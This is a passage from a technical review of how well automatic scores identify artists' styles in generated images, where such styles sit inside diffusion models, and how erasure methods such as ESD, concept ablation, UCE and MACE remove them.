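| John Atkinson Grimshaw | 0.268 | 6 of 6 | 20 of 24 |
| Francisco Goya | 0.255 | 6 of 6 | 23 of 23 |
| Frans Hals | 0.200 | 5 of 6 | 21 of 24 |
| Tōshūsai Sharaku | 0.193 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Francisco de Zurbarán | −0.008 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 23 |
| Isaac Levitan | −0.030 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Gustave Doré | −0.066 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
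| Kawanabe Kyōsai | −0.085 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 21 |

The right artist came first for 88 of 95 pictures in the positive group and 1 of 92 in the negative group. Of the 24 generated imitations of Levitan, 19 were matched to Shishkin, the rival that the real paintings had already suggested. The generators may not be the cause, because the score did almost as badly on Levitan's own work. But a developer who erased Levitan's style and then found that no picture matched him best would not know whether the erasure had worked, because no picture had matched him best before it either.

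Training a generator on the artist's works did not solve the problem. With an adapter trained on Levitan's works, only 9 of 60 pictures were closer to his works than to Shishkin's, and the CSLS correction raised that to 18. The correction helped much more for Kyōsai, raising the count from 2 of 60 to 44.

Even a large positive gap can be misleading. Frochte repeated the Goya prompts without Goya's name, leaving only the technique and the subject, and all 18 pictures still matched Goya best. Few other artists in the collection were represented mainly by prints, so the pictures matched Goya because they looked like etchings. In the same test for Hals, 16 of 18 pictures matched him with his name in the prompt and 10 of 18 without it, so his name made a difference.

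### Copied subjects can raise a style score

A picture can also score well by repeating objects from the reference image. *CleanStyle* (Feng, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that apply the style of one picture to a new subject. IP-Adapter, an older method, had the highest style similarity on CLIP, at 0.885, while no other method exceeded 0.72. But when 43 people chose the result with the most similar style, they picked IP-Adapter's only 1.4 per cent of the time. IP-Adapter also followed the prompts least closely, which is consistent with it copying content.

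Feng and colleagues show pictures that copied unwanted wheat fields and puppets from the reference image yet outscored cleaner results. In *Only-Style*, Aravanis, Filntisis and colleagues (2025) found that copied content also raises similarity on DINO, a network trained on images alone. They therefore used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to check whether features of the reference subject had appeared in the new picture. The model's answer was yes about 30 per cent of the time even when no style had been transferred, so this check needs a baseline too.

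A style score that depends on subject matter can mislead an erasure test. A model that still paints Van Gogh's wheat fields, but in an ordinary manner, could score as if it had his style, while one that paints a convincing Van Gogh of a car park could score too low. CSD's training should reduce this problem, and Somepalli and colleagues show an example in which CSD found the right artist but CLIP found only another picture of a dog. The portrait experiment suggests that CSD's score still depends partly on subject matter.

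### Do the scores agree with people?

In *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) collected 34,608 votes on 864 restyled photographs. People saw two at a time and chose, among other things, which better captured the style of a given artwork. The researchers compared the ranking from these votes with the rankings from automatic scores, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.07 for CSD, 0.04 for Gram matrices and 0.20 for CLIP. A score they trained on the votes reached 0.71, and 0.70 on styles left out of its training data.

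This is a surprisingly poor result for CSD, which was better than untrained people at picking out works by the same artist in a small survey by Somepalli and colleagues. But CSD learned mainly from labels naming a picture's artist or movement, while the voters judged how well a restyled photograph matched the look of one artwork. McKernan's complaint is closer to what the voters judged. CSD also did poorly in *World Editing* (2026), where people judged whether new textures matched a video game's art style. It ranked a matching texture above a non-matching one only 54 per cent of the time.

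People also disagree with one another about style, so no score can match everyone's judgement. Deng and colleagues had new raters repeat some of the comparisons and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on style was 0.55 for two versions of the same photograph and 0.39 for pictures with different subjects and styles.

A newer approach is to show a model examples of a style before it rates a new image. Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *StyleJudge*, trained a small vision-language model to do this. The model is given two photographs with good restyled versions and a short description of the style, then rates a new pair from 1 to 10 for style, preservation of content and quality. The final score is the style rating unless the content or quality rating is 3 or lower, in which case it is the lower of those two.

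StyleJudge's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with human ratings of 728 pairs, which accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was 0.17 for CLIP and 0.04 for Gram matrices. For 150 pairs in two styles that StyleJudge was not trained on, its correlation was 0.38.

LPIPS had a correlation of −0.40 with the ratings when a result closer to the original photograph counted as better. Reversed so that more change counted as better, it predicted the ratings better than StyleJudge did. Lokesh and colleagues explain that most of the test pictures showed a photograph at successive stages of restyling, and people preferred the later stages. The reversed score would rate any drastic change highly, whether or not it was in the right style.

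Only one person rated each pair, and all three raters belonged to the project team. The twelve styles were general, such as watercolour, mosaic and Pop Art. StyleJudge may help check whether a picture looks like a watercolour, but nobody has shown that it can tell McKernan's watercolours from another painter's.

### For which artists does identification hold?

In Frochte's collection, 51 of the 89 artists had a gap above 0.05. In a separate test with artists like these, CSD rated two works by the same artist as more similar than two works by different artists 93 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 71 per cent when the test compared artists in general with their closest rivals. CSD therefore identifies artists such as Hals and Grimshaw reasonably well, since they stand apart from a collection that includes many others working in the same technique. It fails for Levitan and Zurbarán, at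 least with the ordinary score. The comparison needs more etchers to show whether it works for Goya.

When the score can't reliably identify an artist's style, it can often still identify a more general one. It grouped most of the imitations of Levitan with the work of Shishkin, another Russian landscape painter, so a developer could use it to check whether a model paints Russian landscapes of that kind. But that style is much broader than Levitan's, and removing it would also remove Shishkin's.

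Most artists who ask for removal are alive, but Frochte's collection leaves out most contemporary digital illustrators because their work is under copyright. The 70-artist test covered living artists, but it used names and CLIP and did not check how similar their real works were to one another. McKernan's gap could be calculated from their paintings and those of similar artists. It may be small, since Gandikota and colleagues' panel gave works by similar artists almost the same ratings as Stable Diffusion's imitations.

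## Where does a style sit inside an image model?

Style scores measure finished pictures. If each style were a distinct part of the model, a developer could find and delete that part, and the weaknesses of the scores would matter less. One kind of image network does have a separate part for each style, because its designers built it that way.

### A network with a slot for each style

Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur (2016), in *A Learned Representation for Artistic Style*, trained a network to redraw photographs in the manner of paintings. Similar networks could already do this quickly, but each one worked for only one painting. Dumoulin and colleagues made a single network work for many paintings by changing just two numbers per filter:

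$$z=\gamma_s\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\beta_s$$

Here $x$ is a filter's response at one position, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses across the photograph. Subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\sigma$ removes the photograph's own level and contrast, and $\gamma_s$ and $\beta_s$ set new ones for style $s$. Suppose a filter that responds to blue gives 3 in one half of a photograph and 5 in the other. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so the responses become −1 and 1. A style with $\gamma=3$ and $\beta=2$ turns them into −1 and 5, while a style with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=2$ turns them into 1.5 and 2.5, a much weaker contrast.

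Only about 3,000 of the network's 1.6 million or so parameters (0.2 per cent) specify a particular style, and the rest are shared by every style. One version learned ten paintings by Monet, and another learned 32 very different works. A developer could remove a style by deleting its 3,000 parameters, without changing the other styles.

This is as close as any network comes to storing a style like a record in a database, but it works only for a narrow definition of style. The training target for each style was the Gram matrix of a single painting, so ten Monet paintings count as ten styles, and none of them includes his choice of subject.

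Restoring a deleted style would also take little training. Dumoulin and colleagues added Monet's *Plum Trees in Blossom* to the network with 32 styles by training only a new set of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ values. After 5,000 steps, the results were comparable to those of a new network trained for 40,000. The network had not been trained on this painting before, so most of what it needed was already in the shared weights. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that those weights may encode "elements of style", which each style's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ values turn up or down, but they did not test this.

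### Name, look and skills

Stable Diffusion has no separate set of weights for Monet, because the same weights process his name and words like "flower" or "road". The text encoder's vocabulary has a separate entry for each token, but the entry for "Kelly" applies to everyone named Kelly, not just the artist Kelly McKernan.

A general model may link an artist's name to a look, be able to produce that look, and have the broader abilities with colour, line and texture that the look depends on. Breaking the link would make the name useless as a prompt. Removing the ability to produce the look would stop any prompt from producing it, and removing the broader abilities would damage pictures in many other styles.

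The link is the easiest of these to find. In *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote varied prompts that all mentioned Monet's style and passed them through a text encoder. A single direction accounted for most of the variation among the resulting embeddings. They found the same for prompts about aeroplanes, so the pattern isn't specific to styles. It is also unsurprising, since every prompt for a concept named that concept.

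A model can still produce an artist's style after the artist's name stops working as a prompt. Chen and colleagues show models that still produced Van Gogh's style for "Vincent Gogh" or "Starry Night" after earlier methods had blocked "Van Gogh". A user can also leave out names and describe the brushwork and colours.

### Which layers does the name act through?

Researchers first looked for styles inside Stable Diffusion with causal tracing, a method that *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) adapted to image generators. They corrupted the prompt's embedding so that the picture lost the style, then restored the original activity in one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the style back, that layer must carry information about it.

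In Stable Diffusion 1.5, information about style was spread across many layers of the image network but concentrated in the first layer of the text encoder, which looked like a convenient place to edit. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no such single place in the text encoders of two newer models, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd. This concentration seems to be specific to models whose only text encoder is a single CLIP encoder.

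Basu and colleagues then tested this more directly by giving most cross-attention layers a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but giving a few adjacent layers a prompt that asked only for a painting. If the style disappeared, those layers controlled it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 16 cross-attention layers, changing the prompt for two layers, starting at layer 8, was enough to remove the style. In Stable Diffusion XL, it took three of the 70 layers, starting at layer 45. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, covering objects and facts as well as styles, and confirmed the intended change about 93 per cent of the time.

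*StyleProtect* (2025) supports the result for version 1.5, finding that the middle cross-attention layers respond more strongly to words about style than to words about content. The location may depend more on the network's design than on its training images. Basu and colleagues found the same control layers in OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on Midjourney images, but in DeepFloyd the layers changed with the prompt.

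Basu and colleagues changed the layers' inputs but not their weights, so these experiments show where the artist's name affects the image, which is not necessarily where the model stores the style. The same layers controlled the styles of both Van Gogh and Monet, so finding those layers does not separate one artist's style from another's.

To look for neurons linked to individual artists, Basu and colleagues compared the activity of single neurons in these layers with and without an artist's name in the prompt. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons weakened the artist's style. Switching off more removed more of the style but also made the pictures worse, probably because the same neurons help with other visual features.

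Newer generators replace the older image network with a transformer, the design that language models use. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, tested three of these using the names of 1,108 artists. For each artist, they measured how much the name contributed to the image in each block of layers, then gave a neutral prompt to the blocks where it contributed most. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, changing the prompt for four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80 per cent of the artists. Removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12.

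The 80 per cent figure overstates how easily the styles can be isolated. It counts artists whose CSD score fell below a chosen threshold, and a score that started just above the threshold had to fall only slightly. When Zarei and colleagues tried every run of six adjacent blocks, the best one lowered the average CSD score only from 0.848 to 0.767. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025), a study of which words affect which parts of a picture, found that the separation of content from style varied with the prompt and the style.

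### Are styles more spread out than objects?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, argue that an artist's style isn't a compact unit in the way an object is. They took models from which a concept had already been erased and copied one edited cross-attention layer at a time into the original model. They then measured how much each layer suppressed the concept on its own. If $p_u$ is layer $u$'s share of the total effect, their measure of spread is

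$$N=\frac{1}{16\sum_{u=1}^{16}p_u^2}$$

The result is 1 if all 16 layers contribute equally and 0.0625 if only one layer contributes. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for more than 70 concepts of each kind.

| | Artist styles | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across layers | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Share of the effect from the top layer | 21% | 26% | 72% |
| Share from the top five layers | 66% | 70% | 89% |

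Styles are only slightly more spread out than objects. The value for styles, 0.702, is equivalent to about 11 layers contributing equally, and the value for objects, 0.635, to about 10. Celebrities differ much more, but this may be partly because Zhang and colleagues measured them with face recognition and used CLIP for the other two. These figures suggest that neither objects nor styles are compact, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Zhang and colleagues drew.

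The result need not contradict that of Basu and colleagues, who needed only two layers to block a name. Zhang and colleagues were instead measuring where an edit had its effect, which depends partly on how the erasure method distributed its changes.

### Can a sparse autoencoder find a style?

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them by rewriting a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list:

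$$\hat z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\hat z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

$x$ is the original activity, and $\hat z$ lists how strongly each feature is present. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The second formula rebuilds the activity from those features. Training adjusts the weights, $W$ and $b$, to make $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible.

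Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja used this idea for erasure in their 2025 method, SAeUron. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) explains that SAeUron scores the features by their importance to a concept and selects the relevant ones. As the model generates a picture, SAeUron multiplies those features by a negative number and passes the rebuilt activity back to the image network. If a patch of sky had a value of 3 for a feature that responds to swirling strokes, multiplying by −1 would change it to −3 and push the patch away from swirls.

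Basic training gives the autoencoder no definition of a style. A feature for swirls would be useful for suppressing Van Gogh's style, but it would be only one component of that style, and the model might also need it to draw storm clouds. One concept can also split across several features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses labelled examples to prevent this splitting, and reports an average score of 91.5 per cent on an erasure benchmark, but for objects rather than styles. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one list of features for several blocks of the image network and for different stages of noise removal.

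These features may be better suited to finding a concept than to removing it. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses them only to detect which patches of a picture contain the concept. It then replaces those patches' embeddings with ones from elsewhere in the same picture, which keeps the activity within its normal range. This makes sense for a dog in one corner, but Van Gogh's brushwork usually covers the whole canvas, so there may be no unaffected patch to copy.

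### Separating Van Gogh from his flowers

Zhang and colleagues try to find an artist's style by comparing pictures that share either the style or the subject. An earlier version of their paper, *DICE* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026), gives an example with three prompts:

- the anchor, "A flower in the style of Van Gogh"
- the positive, "A road in the style of Van Gogh"
- the negative, "A flower in the style of Monet"

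The program runs all three prompts and records the activity of an early layer for every patch of each picture. It then looks for directions $u$, meaning weighted combinations of the layer's numbers, that maximise

$$\frac{u^{T}\Sigma_{AP}\Sigma_{PA}\,u}{u^{T}(\Sigma_{AA}+\lambda\,\Sigma_{AN}\Sigma_{NA})\,u}$$

The numerator measures what the anchor shares with the positive, which should be Van Gogh's style. The denominator contains the anchor's own variation and a penalty for what the anchor shares with the negative, which should be the flower. The $\Sigma$ terms are covariance matrices, which record how two sets of numbers vary together, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

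In an invented example, $\lambda=0.2$ and the anchor's own variation is 1. A direction for brushwork scores 0.8 on what the anchor shares with the positive and 0.2 on what the anchor shares with the negative, for a ratio of 0.8 / 1.04 = 0.77. A direction for petals scores 0.3 and 0.9, for a ratio of 0.3 / 1.18 = 0.25. The program would therefore rank the brushwork direction higher.

In the later version, which Zhang and colleagues call CAPE, the program keeps the best 15 directions. As the model generates a picture, CAPE subtracts these directions from the keys and values in its self-attention layers, where the regions of the picture exchange information. It subtracts more from patches where the directions are strong, such as those in a swirling sky. CAPE leaves the queries unchanged because they have more to do with layout, and it does not change the model's weights.

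Zhang and colleagues tested CAPE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven artists, three prompts for each and five random starting points. It changed the Gram matrices more than any of the seven methods they compared it with, and a CLIP-based check still recognised 97.5 per cent of the objects in the prompts, also the best result. Two other methods did better at reducing CLIP similarity to the artist's name and at changing the CSD embedding. CAPE therefore seems good at altering texture while keeping the subject, but how much of the style it removes depends on the score used.

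Their own checks also cast doubt on whether the 15 directions represent style. On new sets of pictures, the directions scored 10.157 for shared style and 10.170 for shared content. Swapping the positive and the negative should have produced directions for the flower, but the scores barely changed, at 10.152 and 10.174. The swapped directions also suppressed the style nearly as well, lowering the CLIP score by 2.6 points, compared with 2.7 for the original directions.

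Random directions did worse than the chosen ones but still lowered the score by 1.7 points. In a separate test, ten random directions suppressed the style slightly more than ten chosen ones, but with 15, the chosen ones were about a third better. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing these layers in any direction.

Zhang and colleagues explain the similar scores by saying that style and content share a lot of structure in the model, since Van Gogh's style also affects the outline of an apple. That is plausible, and it resembles A. C. Bradley's claim that a poem's form and substance are inseparable. But it means the method has not separated style from content. Zhang and colleagues also expect difficulty with styles that depend on distorted objects or composition, which would include El Greco's, with its stretched figures.

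### What does finding a direction prove?

A direction that separates Van Gogh's pictures from Monet's shows that the model's activity contains information about how they differ. That difference could be in subject or colour rather than style, and the model may not use the information when it generates images. With thousands of numbers per layer and only a few pictures, a program can also find a direction that separates almost any two groups by chance.

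Changing the activity along the direction is a stronger test. If the style weakens, the direction affects the picture, but a random change of the same size might weaken the style too. CAPE's results show why the two changes need to be compared. A developer would also need to check that the model can still produce other artists' styles and that the target style doesn't return when a prompt describes it without naming the artist.

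A direction that passed these tests might still not be specific to one artist. Contrasting Van Gogh with Monet might yield a direction for thick, swirling paint, which other painters also used. A better test would contrast painters with similar styles, such as Levitan and Shishkin. If no direction could separate them, the model might have learned only the landscape style they share.

### How many pictures does a model need?

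In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how many of an artist's pictures must be in the training data before a model can imitate the artist. The ideal experiment would train many models that differ only in that number, but they put the cost at about $10 million for one artist with 100,000 pictures. They instead compared artists who already had different numbers of pictures in the data.

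They used 400 classical and 400 modern artists, and three versions of Stable Diffusion. To count each artist's pictures, they searched the captions for the artist's name, then used CLIP to discard images that weren't art and CSD to discard art by other people. They generated 1,000 pictures per artist from prompts such as "A painting in the style of X". The imitation score was the average CSD similarity between the generated pictures and the ten training pictures that resembled them most.

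Finally, they ordered the artists by picture count and used change detection, a statistical method that finds where the average of a sequence shifts. For classical artists in version 1.1, those with few pictures scored around 0.2, and the first clear rise came at 112 pictures.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical artists | 112 | 112 | 185 |
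| Modern artists | 198 | 198 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise their results as a threshold of 200 to 600 images, but that range also covers human faces, for which the thresholds were 234 to 527. They conclude that models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times, which doesn't fit their own threshold of 112 for classical artists. There isn't always a single threshold, since the method found another rise at 4,821 images for modern artists in version 1.5.

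The estimate depends on three assumptions: that artists with the same number of pictures are equally easy to imitate, that nothing else affects both the number of pictures and the score, and that every picture contributes equally. To test the first assumption, Verma and colleagues compared artists whose picture counts differed by fewer than ten and found an average difference in score close to zero. But positive and negative differences cancel out in that average, so individual artists could still differ a lot. The second assumption is doubtful because famous artists may have both more pictures and clearer captions.

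Some artists with few pictures had high scores, mostly because captions used another version of their name. Gustav Adolf Mossa appeared to have only 19 pictures, but a search for "Mossa" found 15,850. One art expert rated pictures for 20 of the artists and agreed with the predicted side of the threshold for 19. That is encouraging, but CSD is a weak test of individual style for some artists. The classical set includes both Levitan and Shishkin, and a model could get a fairly high score for one by producing pictures in the other's style.

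All the prompts contained the artist's name, so the threshold mainly reflects the link between the name and the look. The differences between versions fit this. Versions 1.1 and 1.5 share a text encoder and have the same thresholds, while version 2.1 has a different encoder and higher thresholds, and Verma and colleagues think the encoder is the main reason. The model might still be able to produce the look of an artist below the threshold from a description, using what it learned from other people's pictures.

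The models in the study all date from 2022, and Verma and colleagues do not claim that the numbers apply to other models. Even for these models, a particular artist could not safely rely on the threshold. McKernan knew of just over 50 of their works in the training data. If that was close to the full number, McKernan would fall below the imitation threshold for modern artists, yet Gandikota and colleagues thought Stable Diffusion had clearly captured McKernan's style.

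## How do erasure methods take a style out?

A developer who wants Stable Diffusion to stop generating images in Van Gogh's style can target his name, the look of his paintings or the broader skills behind that look. Most erasure methods work mainly on the name, because it is all they start from. They differ in how the model responds to the name afterwards, and in whether the developer retrains the weights, calculates new ones or leaves them unchanged.

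### Training a model against its own guidance

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs no pictures by Van Gogh, only his name. Guidance exaggerates the difference that the name makes to the predicted noise. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified such differences tenfold and decoded them into pictures, the styles were visible. ESD trains the model to move the opposite way:

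$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ for the weights in training. The prompt $c$ is "Van Gogh", and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure, usually 1. One update has four steps:

1. The model in training starts to generate a picture from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway.
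2. The frozen model predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, with the name and without it.
3. The program combines the two predictions into the target on the right of the formula.
4. The model in training makes its own prediction with the name, and the program adjusts its weights slightly to bring that prediction closer to the target.

ESD repeats this 1,000 times. In the earlier guidance example, the model predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, so ESD's target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the prediction without the prompt stays at 0.2, a guidance setting of 7.5 now gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 originally. Typing "Van Gogh" then pushes the picture away from his style as strongly as it used to push towards it.

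The formula follows from a goal about probabilities:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, and "Van Gogh" describes the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. With $\eta=1$, the edited model should produce the second picture eight times as often as the first. This goal doesn't specify what the model should produce instead when prompted for a Van Gogh. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", the model sometimes left out the crosses but still drew churches. Erasing "Van Gogh" could similarly remove the swirls but keep the colours.

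The developer must also choose which layers to train. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it affects how the model responds to the artist's name. ESD-u changes the other layers, so it affects the look of the artist's work whatever the prompt contains. ESD-u must also affect some skills the model uses for several styles, since it removed parts of Van Gogh's manner from other artists' styles.

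Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for named styles and tested it on those of McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the manga series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. The panel's average rating fell from 3.21 for Stable Diffusion's imitations to 1.12 for pictures made after an ESD-x edit, where 1 is the minimum. Two methods that steer a picture away from the name during generation had less effect. Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the rating to 2.00, and a negative prompt, which lists things to avoid, lowered it to 2.22.

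The 1.12 is also far below the 3.16 that real works by similar artists received. If ESD-x had removed only what distinguishes McKernan's style from Kirbi Fagan's, the edited model's pictures should have scored about as well as Fagan's. It seems to have also removed much of what the two artists share. But the prompts all named the artist, as in "Art by Kelly McKernan", so the ratings don't show whether the model could still produce the style from a description.

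### Replacing the style with a substitute

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) specify what the model should generate in place of the style. Their method, concept ablation, trains the model to respond to "Van Gogh painting" as it would to "painting". A user who asks for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh should then get an ordinary painting of olive trees.

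In theory, the method minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the pictures that the two prompts produce. In practice, this comes down to comparing noise predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^*)\big\|\Big]$$

Here $c$ is an ordinary painting prompt, $c^*$ is the same prompt with "in the style of Van Gogh" added, and $w_t$ is a weight for the noise level. Training holds the prediction for $c$ fixed and changes only the prediction for $c^*$. If the model predicts 0.22 for "painting" and 0.3 for "Van Gogh painting", concept ablation lowers the 0.3 to 0.22. ESD would lower it further, to 0.1.

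Kumari and colleagues collect 200 prompts similar to the word "painting", have the model generate 1,000 pictures from them, and add the artist's name to the prompts. Training takes about five minutes. To save memory, they assume that the model's response to plain painting prompts hardly changes, instead of keeping a frozen copy of the model. They also continue the model's ordinary training on those prompts, which helps keep the assumption true. They first tried training the model to do worse on the unwanted concept, but this also spoiled closely related concepts.

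Concept ablation changes only how the model responds to prompts that contain the artist's name. If the name is slightly misspelt, the model can still produce the style. Kumari and colleagues found that this happened more easily when they trained only the text encoder's embeddings than when they trained the cross-attention layers.

"Painting" may not be the best substitute. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested different substitutes on 25 kinds of object in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. To erase the English springer, a breed of spaniel, they tried a synonym, two related breeds, the general word "dog", two unrelated things and an empty prompt. The synonym did the least harm to other concepts but barely erased the springer. Unrelated substitutes did about as much harm as the empty prompt, nearly all of it to similar dogs.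 The best compromise was a closely related breed, the Clumber spaniel.

Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for such a relative during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{s}\Big[\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(e)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(s)\big\|^2+\lambda\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(s)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(s)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $e$ is the name to erase, $s$ is the substitute, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Training changes the weights to make the total small, so that the name produces what the substitute used to produce and the substitute's own output stays the same. The search for $s$ instead picks whatever makes the total large. This rules out synonyms, which make the first term small, and favours concepts that the edit disturbs, which are usually closely related to $e$. The substitute can also be a mixture of several words.

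Bui and colleagues tried the method on the five styles from the ESD study. They had no reliable way to detect a style, so they used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the prompts. The erased artist scored 22.44, compared with 21.57 under their earlier method, which means the erasure was slightly weaker. The other artists scored 30.45, which is slightly better than the earlier 30.13. The advantage of using a close relative is therefore much clearer for dogs than for painters.

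Replacing a concept with a close relative also causes a problem for painters that it doesn't cause for dogs. The nearest substitute for Levitan might be Shishkin. Someone who typed "Levitan" would then get Russian birches in Shishkin's manner, and the CSD score might barely change. For McKernan, the nearest substitute might be another living artist, who would have the same complaint.

### Calculating the new weights directly

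A developer can also skip training and calculate the new weights with a formula. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do this for the two tables of weights in each cross-attention layer that turn a word's embedding into a key and a value. Their method, UCE, takes a list $E$ of names to erase and a list $P$ of names to preserve. For each table it finds the $W$ that minimises

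$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\big\|Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\big\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\big\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\big\|^2$$

where $c_i$ is the embedding of an erased name such as "Van Gogh", $c_i^*$ is the embedding of its substitute, such as "art", and $c_j$ is the embedding of a preserved name such as "Monet". This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, and it has an exact solution:

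$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}W^{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^{T}+\sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The first bracket collects the outputs that the names should now have, and the inverse corrects for the overlap between their embeddings. The calculation takes less than a minute.

As an invented example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the table has one row, (1, 5). Monet's embedding, (1, 0), gives an output of 1. Van Gogh's, (0.6, 0.8), gives 0.6 + 4 = 4.6. The word "art" gives 1.4. The new table has to keep Monet at 1 and move Van Gogh to 1.4, and the only row that does both is (1, 1).

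Gauguin is on neither list and has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). His output drops from 3.8 to 1.4, so typing his name now has the same effect as typing Van Gogh's. Adding him to the preserved list would help only partly, because a row of two numbers can't satisfy three such constraints exactly. Real tables are much larger, but they have the same problem when the lists are long.

Gandikota and colleagues tested that limit on 1,000 artists by erasing some and preserving the rest. With up to 100 artists erased, pictures from ordinary prompts stayed about as good as before. With 500 erased, the model's output had largely collapsed, and the pictures' FID, which measures how far generated pictures as a group are from real photographs, had risen from 14.5 to 72.4.

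*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) moves the edit into the text encoder, where "Van Gogh" becomes "art" before the image network receives anything. It reports erasing up to 1,000 artists' styles. Styles were easier to erase than its other targets, requiring changes to only four of the encoder's layers instead of the usual eleven. This makes sense if the edit only has to redirect a name. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on the UCE formula by repeating the calculation to obtain a table with many zeros.

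Redirecting the words "Van Gogh" may not be enough, because the text encoder also puts information from them into the embeddings of the other words in the prompt. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this by replacing the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt and finding that the model still draws a puppy.

MACE begins with the words around the artist's name. For a prompt such as "a road in the style of Van Gogh", it recalculates the tables that turn words into keys and values, so that "road" and "style" produce the ones they would if the prompt named something generic instead. It then trains a separate adapter for each artist to stop regions of the picture from responding to the name. Each adapter is trained on eight generated pictures for 50 updates. Most of this training uses the later stages of noise removal, because the early stages set a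 general layout that many prompts share. Another least-squares calculation merges all the adapters into one set of weights.

Lu and colleagues used several methods to erase the styles of 100 artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated pictures in the styles of those artists and of 100 others. The table shows the CLIP scores, which measure how well the pictures matched their prompts. A good method should lower the score for the erased artists (first column) but not for the others (second column).

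| Method | Erased artists | Other artists |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 29.63 | 28.90 |
| Concept ablation | 29.26 | 28.54 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 |

Concept ablation had almost no effect at this scale. ESD lowered both scores by about the same amount, so it weakened the model's response to artists' names in general. MACE did best overall, although UCE and ESD erased the chosen names more thoroughly.

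UCE's FID was 77.7 in this test, whereas Gandikota and colleagues had used it to erase 100 artists without much harm. The results probably differ because Gandikota and colleagues preserved 900 other artists, while Lu and colleagues apparently preserved only about 100. A developer who uses UCE therefore needs a long list of artists to protect as well as a list of those to erase.

UCE and MACE both target the artist's name, and MACE also targets the traces the name leaves in nearby words in the prompt. Neither formula includes a measure of how Van Gogh's pictures look, so a prompt that only describes his brushwork may still produce his style.

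### Changing the activity during generation

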